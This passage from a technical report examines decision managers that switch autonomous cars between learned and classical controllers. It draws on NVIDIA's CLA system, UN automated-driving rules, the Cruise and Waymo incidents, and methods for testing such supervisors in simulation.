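Nearly all the decision managers described so far ran in simulators, on small robots or on model cars. NVIDIA has described a production car with the same main parts: a learned controller, a conventional one and a component that chooses between them.

### NVIDIA's two stacks in the Mercedes-Benz CLA

Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, explained the car's software in a speech at the CES trade show in January 2026, transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026*. The learned controller is Alpamayo, a neural network that turns camera images into steering, braking and acceleration. It was trained on recordings of human drivers, artificially generated driving video and hundreds of thousands of carefully labelled examples. The network outputs a planned path and an explanation of what it is about to do and why.

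A second, classical stack runs at the same time. NVIDIA designed it so that engineers can trace its decisions, which Huang said took six or seven years. A component he called a "policy and safety evaluator" chooses between the two. Alpamayo drives if the evaluator has enough confidence that it can do so safely in the current situation; otherwise, the classical stack takes over.

This design broadly follows the Simplex architecture, with Alpamayo as the performant controller and the classical stack as the safety controller. Both stacks run all the time, so the classical one should need no warm-up before taking over. The evaluator could also compare the two planned paths, although Huang didn't say whether it does.

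Huang also didn't say how the evaluator measures confidence, which is the most important detail about it. It could use Alpamayo's own estimate, the score of a separate OOD detector, or the result of a collision check on the planned path. Alpamayo's own estimate would be the least reliable in unfamiliar conditions, where networks can be confidently wrong. He gave no threshold, no rule for returning control to Alpamayo, and no figures for how often the classical stack drives or the evaluator chooses badly. NVIDIA's product page describes a "dual-stack architecture" with a safety-certified classical stack, but doesn't mention the evaluator.

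Huang also said that every line of the system's code is safety certified, and that the safety-rating programme NCAP had just rated the CLA the world's safest car. Neither claim shows that the evaluator switches at the right moment, because code certification mostly concerns how developers wrote and checked the code, and NCAP ratings concern crash protection and features such as emergency braking.

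It is also unclear whether the two stacks are independent. Huang described the car's sensors as diverse and redundant, but didn't say which ones each stack uses. If the stacks share a front camera, a fault in that camera could disable both.

For now, the car's driver is a further fallback. In Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026), Mercedes chief executive Ola Källenius calls the software "a very sophisticated level two system". At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to step in at any moment. NVIDIA labels the system "Level 2++", but the driver is still responsible under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the UN rule for this kind of driver assistance.

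A supervising driver makes the car safer but also makes its crash record harder to interpret. If drivers corrected 99 of every 100 bad choices by the evaluator, only the remaining one could show up in the crash record. Records of how often drivers had to take over, and which stack was driving each time, would be much better evidence of how well the evaluator chooses.

### The stop of last resort

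When none of its controllers can continue, a vehicle without a supervising driver has to reach a minimal risk condition. The term comes from SAE J3016, the industry standard that defines the levels of driving automation. According to BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020), the British standards body defined the term in January 2020 as a state in which the likelihood of a collision is as low as possible, then changed the definition in June to a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash.

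The newer wording is easier to check, because anyone can see whether a car has stopped, and it is also easier to satisfy. A car that stops in a motorway lane because its cameras have failed may well have reduced its risk of crashing, but it hasn't minimised that risk if it could have reached the hard shoulder.

BSI lists mechanical breakdown and failure of the driving system among the reasons for such a stop. A Level 3 car may also have to stop because its user has ignored a request to take over. At that level, the system does all the driving but expects a user to respond to its requests (Hogan Lovells, 2021). A Level 4 system must reach the stop without help.

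BSI's remaining example is a car that leaves its operational design domain (ODD), the maker's written description of the conditions the system is designed for, such as "city streets below 60 km/h, no snow". Heavy rain can be inside the ODD and still be out-of-distribution (OOD) because the developers collected too few rainy images. A car can check some ODD limits without any learned component, for instance by comparing its position with a map, but no simple sensor can check whether an image resembles the training data.

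Standards cover the stop itself more than the decision to stop. iTeh Standards' *ISO 23793-1:2024* (2024) summarises the international standard for these manoeuvres. The standard sorts them into types, sets principles for choosing among them, and provides tests for the two simplest, which are stopping in a straight line and stopping while following the lane. It doesn't cover the detection methods that trigger a manoeuvre, so a car could pass every test without being able to detect when it should stop.

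### What the new UN rules leave to the maker

An older UN rule, Regulation 157, covers only automated lane keeping. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum approved rules for automated driving as a whole, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The rules come in two versions because countries belong to different treaties. One is a global technical regulation, which each country has to write into its own law. The other, UN Regulation No. 185, lets a vehicle approved in one member country be sold in the others.

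| Rule | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Global technical regulation | Established on 24 June 2026; has no force in a country until that country adopts it |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Not yet in force; takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object |
| China's GB 44721:2026 | Published on 30 July 2026; applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028 |

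The United States, China and the EU all voted for the global technical regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The date for Regulation No. 185 follows from a notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to the treaty's members on 30 July. Many robotaxis will operate outside both versions for some time. The law firm Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States won't turn the text into national regulations (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

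According to Sidley's analysis of the January 2026 draft, makers must describe their system's ODD, including its geographic limits, road types, weather, lighting and other traffic. They must also present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. The driving requirements are qualitative. For example, the system must not cause a collision, and it must detect and respond to whatever is relevant to its driving. The draft sets no numerical performance limits and requires no particular technology.

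The rules require a car to handle the edges of its ODD. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, lists safe management of these boundaries among the draft's requirements, including coming to a stopped state where necessary. The UN text calls that state a *mitigated* risk condition. The manufacturer decides how the car recognises that it is near a boundary. It could use an OOD detector, but the rules require no particular technology, so a car without one could presumably comply if its safety case were convincing.

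The maker also chooses the manoeuvre. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposed explanation of the rules, the rules determine when a car must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or what the end state is. Under the proposal, the car is expected to come to a full stop with the parking brake on. Examples include stopping in lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the motorway and driving to the nearest parking spot. These cover much of the range of fallbacks a decision manager could have, and they carry very different risks.

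The rules separate features that need a user who can take over from features that don't. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, a feature that relies on a user must check that the person is ready and bring the car to a safe state if nobody responds. In spring 2026, it was unsettled whether the two kinds of feature should also stop in different ways. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafters proposed leaving out an explanation of the differences because they hadn't fully explored them.

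China's standard is stricter on this point. GlobalAutoRegs reports that if the user of a Level 3 car fails to take over, the car must perform a stopping manoeuvre and be able to change lanes to do so.

Leaving the method open is reasonable while the technology is changing quickly, because a rule requiring today's detectors could lock in a one-second delay. But it also makes independent checking more important. Consumer Reports argues that the draft's standard, that a system be as safe as a competent and careful human driver, is insufficient without objective criteria. It also warns that a safety case could become a paperwork exercise if nobody outside the company evaluates it.

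In April 2026, SAE, the engineering association behind J3016, pointed out that the regulation's text didn't require manufacturers to report a stop in an unsafe place, or conflicts with other traffic on the way to a stop. According to the GlobalAutoRegs entry, the regulation also doesn't define an unsafe place to stop. A car that stops just past a blind bend, or nearly hits a cyclist while pulling over, could therefore count as having completed its fallback.

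### A wrong fallback after a collision

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reported that it then started to pull over with her pinned underneath and dragged her 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

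Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the cause. IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* and Carrier Management (2024) summarise its findings, from which the decision can be reconstructed:

1. Before the crash, the robotaxi correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car.
2. After hitting her, it failed to detect where she was. It also misjudged which part of its own body had hit her, and its estimate of its own position was wrong.
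3. It classified the crash as a side impact.
4. It therefore pulled over towards the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.

Pulling over makes sense after a side impact from another vehicle, because it clears the lane. It was unsuitable here because the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. A reachability check on the pullover path might not have prevented the dragging either, because the software had lost track of where the woman was.

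No OOD detector appears in these findings. A detector might have raised an alarm, because a pedestrian thrown into the car's path from the side must be very rare in training data. But pulling over is one of the usual responses to an alarm, and a manager that chose it would have caused the same harm.

The robotaxi had been tracking a pedestrian, detected an impact and then lost track of her, which is a reason to suspect that she was under the car. A simpler rule that kept the car still in that situation would have been more useful. It would occasionally block a lane unnecessarily, but under the expected-cost rule even a small chance of a trapped person would justify the delay.

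The consequences for Cruise were severe, partly because of how it dealt with the authorities. According to Cruise, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, stating in part that Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise halted its operations. Koopman (2024), an analysis of the crash by the autonomous-vehicle safety researcher Philip Koopman, reports that many of the company's leaders lost their jobs and that it cut 24% of its workforce.

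The evidence comes only from Cruise's side. The company commissioned both Exponent's technical analysis and a companion report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose clients included Cruise and General Motors, as Smith (2024) points out. The public version of the technical analysis is redacted. Still, the findings reflect badly on Cruise, so they are less likely to be too favourable to it.

### Remote assistance in a power cut

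Two years later, Waymo's robotaxis in the same city had the opposite problem and stood still when they should have moved. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

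Waymo gave its explanation in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then proceeds in turn. Sometimes a car first requests a confirmation check, which IoT Insider says goes to a human support team. This is remote assistance, in which a person advises the car from a distance but normally doesn't steer it. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, but the requests came in faster than usual and formed a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

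The whole fleet shares remote assistance as a fallback, so too many requests at once can overload it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 people each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On an ordinary day with 10 requests a minute, hardly any car has to wait. If a power cut raises the rate to 60, the backlog grows by 20 requests a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait seven and a half minutes. Waiting cars make no new requests, so the backlog eventually stops growing, but by then a large part of the fleet is stopped in the road.

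This is a citywide common-cause failure. Each request may have been a sensible precaution for the car that made it, but one event caused them all, and staffing that was adequate for scattered problems couldn't handle thousands of dark traffic lights at once.

Some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, according to a comment from Stanford CIS, a Stanford law school centre, so staff might have to free particular cars first. This is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. A support team that answers requests in order of arrival could spend its time on cars that are still blocked.

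In its account, Waymo doesn't mention an OOD detector or explain what makes a car request confirmation. The cars already had a rule for dark traffic lights, so a dark light was not a new situation for them. The number of dark lights across the city was unusual, but a detector that examines one car's camera images would not register it. An operator could detect such an event more easily from the fleet's total rate of confirmation requests.

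As the power cut continued, Waymo paused its service in the area and directed the cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves. Unlike the earlier fallback, this one mostly avoided blocking traffic, but Waymo switched to it only after the streets were congested. If each car had been programmed to look for a parking space after, say, a minute without an answer, it wouldn't have needed an order from headquarters.

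Waymo then decided to make its cars rely less on confirmation. It described the checks as a precaution from its early deployment that no longer suited the size of its fleet. A software update gives the cars information about regional power cuts so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. In the queue example, cutting the requests from 60 to 30 a minute would have prevented the backlog.

Fewer checks also give people fewer chances to catch a mistake. Whether the time saved justifies that risk depends on how often the support team overruled the car, and Waymo gave no figure in its post. The update would need to be very good to replace staff who stopped a dangerous crossing in one of every 20 checks, but most of the waiting was unnecessary if they approved the car's plan 999 times in 1,000.

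The update also addresses only one kind of event. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should now require proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could knock out traffic lights, block streets with debris and overload the mobile network at the same time. Cars might be unable to reach the support team, so they need a way to get off the road without its help.

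Outsiders can't yet judge how heavily robotaxis rely on remote staff. They can't tell from the figure of 7,000 junctions how many requests the cars made, how long they waited or how many got stuck. Consumer Reports wants American crash and incident reports to state whether the car was outside its operational design domain, whether it had started a fallback, whether anyone was assisting it remotely, and the distance driven. Researchers could then compare how often different fleets use each fallback and how often it goes wrong.

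## How to test whether the decision manager helps

Until robotaxi operators publish such records, most evidence about decision managers has to come from simulators and test tracks. Many of these tests evaluate only the monitor. For example, *EvoEye* (2026) reports the precision and recall of collision warnings from a monitor for Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, with thresholds set for false-alarm rates of 1% and 5%. These figures are useful for comparing monitors, but even a correct warning improves safety only if the car then takes a better action than it otherwise would have.

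*AutoAgent0* describes two simulated runs in which the warning made no difference. In one, animals were crossing the road and a safe-distance rule requested braking, but the software kept the learned controller's plan because it scored higher, and the run ended in collisions. In the other, a monitor of the network's uncertainty raised a warning near a pedestrian, but the warning didn't last the three consecutive updates needed to trigger an intervention, and the car hit the pedestrian. A useful test therefore has to be closed-loop, so that the manager's choices move the car and the car's new position changes the next measurements.

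### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it | Why it can mislead on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Per route or kilometre, by severity | A stationary car has few |
| Route completion | Share of the route driven | A reckless car may finish |
| Travel time | Average over completed runs | Leaves out the failures |
| Missed switches | The learned controller crashes where the fallback would not have | Constant use of the fallback gives zero |
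| Needless switches | The fallback takes over from a controller that would have coped | Never switching gives zero |
| Time in fallback | Share of driving time | Includes necessary and needless use |
| Time to safe state | From the start of the hazard until the car has stopped or regained a safe margin | Leaves out runs that never get there |

The choice of measure can reverse a result. When *AutoAgent0*'s researchers added only the rule-based checker to a driving network, collisions fell from 0.445 to 0.095 per route, but the share of successful routes also fell, from 63.4% to 60.0%. In a separate comparison on 160 routes, the safe-distance rule raised the average driving score from 66.7 to 69.5 and lowered the success rate from 63.8% to 55.6%. (CARLA's driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and other infractions.)

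Missed and needless switches are harder to count because they depend on what would have happened with the other controller. In a simulator, testers can save the simulation just before a switch and replay it with each controller, several times because traffic is partly random. If the learned controller crashes in 6 of 20 replays and the fallback crashes in 1 of 20, the switch was justified, even though the learned controller would usually have avoided a crash.

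Dividing the time to a safe state into stages also helps. If a car travelling at 50 km/h brakes at 6 m/s² after the β-VAE detector's average delay of 0.97 seconds, it takes 3.3 seconds and about 30 metres to stop, including the delay. An instant detector would reduce that time by less than a third.

### A test procedure

1. Choose routes that nobody used to train the controllers or set the thresholds, and create a normal and an altered version of each. *Fail2Drive* (2026), the CARLA benchmark used to test *AutoAgent0*, pairs routes in this way. According to *BLUE* (2026), a paper on language-based driving models, the benchmark has 100 pairs with an average length of 219 metres, and the road, starting points and traffic conditions stay the same within each pair. A difference in results therefore comes from the alteration.
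2. Inject problems one at a time and then in combination: rain or glare, a blocked camera or frozen speed reading, a pedestrian who runs at the car. Tsai and Hariri define each injected fault by its type, trigger, duration, severity and expected hazard. Their faults affect high-level commands, but the same five entries would let another laboratory reproduce a sensor fault.
3. Vary the time of onset and the car's speed. Rain that begins ten seconds before a pedestrian appears mainly tests the fallback, while rain that begins at the same moment tests the detection delay.
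4. Run every version of the system with the same routes, traffic settings and fault schedule.
5. Repeat the routes without faults to count needless switches. This set should be large, because most real driving is uneventful.
6. Check the logs to confirm that the manager actually switched.

Testing every combination of three kinds of problem, three severities, five onset times and four speeds takes 180 runs per route for each version of the system. With ten routes and six versions, that is 10,800 runs before any repetition, so testers may have to sample the combinations at random.

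### What each comparison isolates

| Compare the full system with | To find out |
|---|---|
| The learned controller alone | Whether the manager and fallback improve anything |
| The fallback alone | Whether the learned controller is worth using |
| Random switches of the same number and length | Whether the timing of the alarms matters |
| The same system with a perfect detector | How much better detection could help |
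| The same system with switching disabled | Whether the manager has side effects |

Testers need to compare the manager with random switching because a manager can reduce crashes just by using a safer controller more often. Suppose the learned controller crashes 20 times in 1,000 hours, the fallback crashes 5 times, and the manager uses the fallback 30% of the time. Using the fallback at random for the same share of the time would give $0.7 \times 20 + 0.3 \times 5 = 15.5$ crashes. If the manager also had 15.5, its alarms would be no better than random timing, even though it had cut crashes by more than a fifth. If it had 8, good timing would account for 7.5 of the 12 crashes avoided. This calculation assumes that switching itself causes no crashes, so testers should run the random version instead of only calculating its result.

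*AutoAgent0* includes a partial version of this comparison, in which the system picks a recovery manoeuvre at random. The checker still decides when to intervene, so the comparison tests the choice of manoeuvre but not the timing.

To simulate a perfect detector, testers can have the simulator send the manager an alarm exactly when the injected condition begins. Any remaining crashes come from the switching rule, the fallback or a lack of time. A perfect OOD detector would still raise alarms at harmless novelty, so testers could also use the replays to build a perfect predictor of controller failure. *AutoAgent0* provides a similar estimate from a test with the simulator's true scene data, in which more than half of the failures remained.

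### A supervisor that never switched

In *Causal Scene Narration*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a decision manager whose measured effect did not come from switching controllers. Their learned controller is LMDrive, a network that drives using camera images, lidar and written instructions. The paper mainly proposes improving the instructions. For example, LMDrive receives one sentence telling it to turn left but yield to the pedestrian 12 metres away, instead of separate messages about the turn and the pedestrian.

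The researchers combined this with a supervisor that follows the Simplex design. Its safety controller is CARLA's rule-based Traffic Manager, which knows the map and the true positions of other road users. The supervisor has two switching rules:

- **Wrong direction:** on the approach to a turn, the end of LMDrive's planned path must point more than 20 degrees towards the correct side.
- **Stuck car:** if the throttle is above 20%, the car must exceed 0.1 metres per second within about 1.5 seconds.

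If LMDrive breaks either rule, the Traffic Manager drives for at least a second. The supervisor also limits steering to 80% of its maximum and throttle to 90% at every step, even when LMDrive follows both rules.

Li and colleagues tested ten configurations on 16 routes in eight simulated towns, with five repetitions each. Four routes were at night, five in rain, three in dense fog and four on clear days. They used the original LMDrive and a version with further training on ranked driving examples. The most relevant results are:

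| Configuration | Driving score with 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Original LMDrive | 32.54 ± 3.00 |
| Original, with supervisor | 34.10 ± 2.25 |
| Retrained LMDrive | 32.49 ± 3.34 |
| Retrained, with supervisor | 33.17 ± 1.42 |
| Retrained, with emergency braking monitor | 22.02 ± 4.07 |
| Retrained, with better instructions | 40.45 ± 3.79 |
| Retrained, with better instructions and supervisor | 35.74 ± 1.37 |

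The researchers logged 96 runs of the retrained model with the supervisor, half of them with better instructions. Neither switching rule fired, so the Traffic Manager never drove, and the runs provide no evidence about how well it would have done. Without these logs, a reader might conclude from the scores that switching helps LMDrive slightly with ordinary instructions and harms it with better ones.

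Li and colleagues blame the steering limit for the 4.71-point loss. They say that LMDrive steered more sharply to avoid hazards when given better instructions, and the limit cut those manoeuvres short. This is plausible, since no other part of the supervisor could change the commands in the logged runs. But they didn't test the supervisor without its limits or report how often the limits took effect. Comparing four versions (no supervisor, limits only, switching only, and both) would test the explanation. To trigger the direction rule, testers would also have to inject wrong turns, for example by replacing some planned left turns with a straight path.

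The size of the loss is also uncertain. The two 95% intervals overlap slightly, and combining them as if they were independent gives a loss of about $4.7 \pm 4.0$ points. Repeating the same 16 routes reveals little about other routes. For the original LMDrive, the better instructions scored 3.96 points higher on average than a plain list of the same facts, but they did better on only five routes and worse on seven. Li and colleagues' interval across routes ran from −3.86 to 13.41.

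The emergency braking monitor did switch, braking whenever the estimated time to a collision fell below two seconds. Frequent false alarms made the car stop and restart until it timed out. The slower driving didn't make the car safer either, since the infraction score, for which 1 means no infractions, fell from 0.754 to 0.658.

### How many runs are enough

A test with no failures sets only an upper limit on the failure rate. If each run fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance is 5%:

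$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A single failure raises the number of runs needed to support a 1% limit from 299 to 473. The formula also applies to switches, so if the supervisor never switches in 96 runs, the result is still compatible with a switching rate of up to 3.1%.

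Showing that a manager helps takes more runs than showing that failures are rare. Suppose the manager cuts the failure rate from 2% to 1%. A conventional test with an 80% chance of detecting this difference needs about 2,300 runs with the manager and as many without it. Using the same routes and traffic for both sets of runs can reduce the number needed.

Even 2,995 successful runs may be weak evidence for a road vehicle. A failure rate of 0.1% per run would mean a failure every 50 hours if each run were three minutes of ordinary driving, but it might be excellent if each run contained a rare emergency. The runs must also represent the conditions the car will drive in, because thousands of repetitions on one dry street can't establish a failure rate for wet motorways.

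### From the simulator to the road

Fallbacks that read true positions from the simulator make a manager seem to perform better than it would on a road. Testers could instead give the fallback the same delayed and damaged sensor data that a real one would receive. Li and colleagues similarly altered the facts in their written instructions, adding distance errors of about 5 metres and omitting up to 20% of road users, and the driving score didn't fall. But random omissions are much easier to cope with than a persistent failure. If a pedestrian has an independent 20% chance of being absent from each frame, the chance of ten absences in a row is about one in ten million, but a detection network in heavy rain might miss the pedestrian in all ten frames.

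Low-speed tests can also hide problems with reaction and braking distance. Nesti and colleagues drove their rover along a corridor course of about 20 metres, normally at no more than 1 metre per second. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the safety monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond lidar cycle. At 1 metre per second, the rover covers 10 centimetres in that time, while a car at 50 km/h covers 1.4 metres. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the car's would be about 190 times as long at the same braking rate.

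Computing delays also matter more at higher speeds. In *AutoAgent0*'s measurements on shared graphics cards, the driving network typically took 0.40 seconds to plan a path, but 5% of the calls took more than 1.33 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels over 18 metres in 1.33 seconds. A simulator that pauses while the network plans hides this delay, so a closed-loop test should run in real time on the computer that the car will use.

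Vehicle-in-the-loop testing, which Nesti and colleagues plan for future work, is a useful intermediate step. A real vehicle drives on a test track while a simulator copies its movements and feeds it artificial sensor data. The test therefore includes real tyres, brakes and computing delays, while any pedestrian in the road is simulated.

### The safety argument for the manager itself

Driving tests can't cover every way the manager's software or hardware might fail, so a safety case also needs evidence about the manager as a component. Hodge and colleagues recommend measurable requirements, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate, instead of a general demand for a "robust" detector. For the manager, developers could add a maximum time between an alarm and the change of controller, and a required response to each internal fault.

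**The decision manager must run on time.** In the pendulum experiment of Nesti and colleagues, the safety monitor runs every 2 milliseconds and the control task every 4. Calculating how close the pendulum is to instability took less than half a microsecond. The slowest complete exchange with the neural network took 3.976 milliseconds, 0.024 milliseconds under the 4-millisecond limit. This was the longest of 10,000 measurements, so a slower exchange could still occur.

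**The manager must fail safely.** The pendulum's monitor checks whether the network's latest command is recent, so that a late command can trigger a switch to the safety controller. The manager can also freeze or crash, so a separate hardware timer could start an emergency stop if the manager stops sending its regular signal. Testers should halt the manager's software at random moments, delay its messages and corrupt its inputs, then check that the car still reaches a safe state.

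The switching rule itself can also be incomplete. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a stability guarantee requires the monitor to predict the pendulum's state one step ahead, because a single bad command might put the pendulum beyond recovery. They left out the prediction to save computing time, partly because the problem never occurred in their experiments, but a safety case for a car would need a stronger reason for leaving it out.

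**The decision manager must not share faults with the learned controller.** Nesti and colleagues run the neural network and the safety functions in separate virtual machines, each with its own processor cores, memory and devices. In one test, they simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The safety functions still limited the rover's speed near walls, and the rover finished the course without an emergency stop. The attack changed only one number, so it was a mild test of the separation.

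The two virtual machines still share a chip, and the safety controller relies on the same lidar distances as the neural network, although it doesn't use the camera. A lidar that failed to detect a glass door could mislead the network, the monitor and the safety controller at once. An OOD detector can have a similar weakness. Hodge and colleagues distinguish detectors built into the driving model from separate ones that run alongside it. A built-in detector needs less computing but depends closely on the model it monitors, while a separate one can work independently of it. Even a separate detector needs its own sensor if the safety case claims that a camera fault can't disable both the detector and the driving model.
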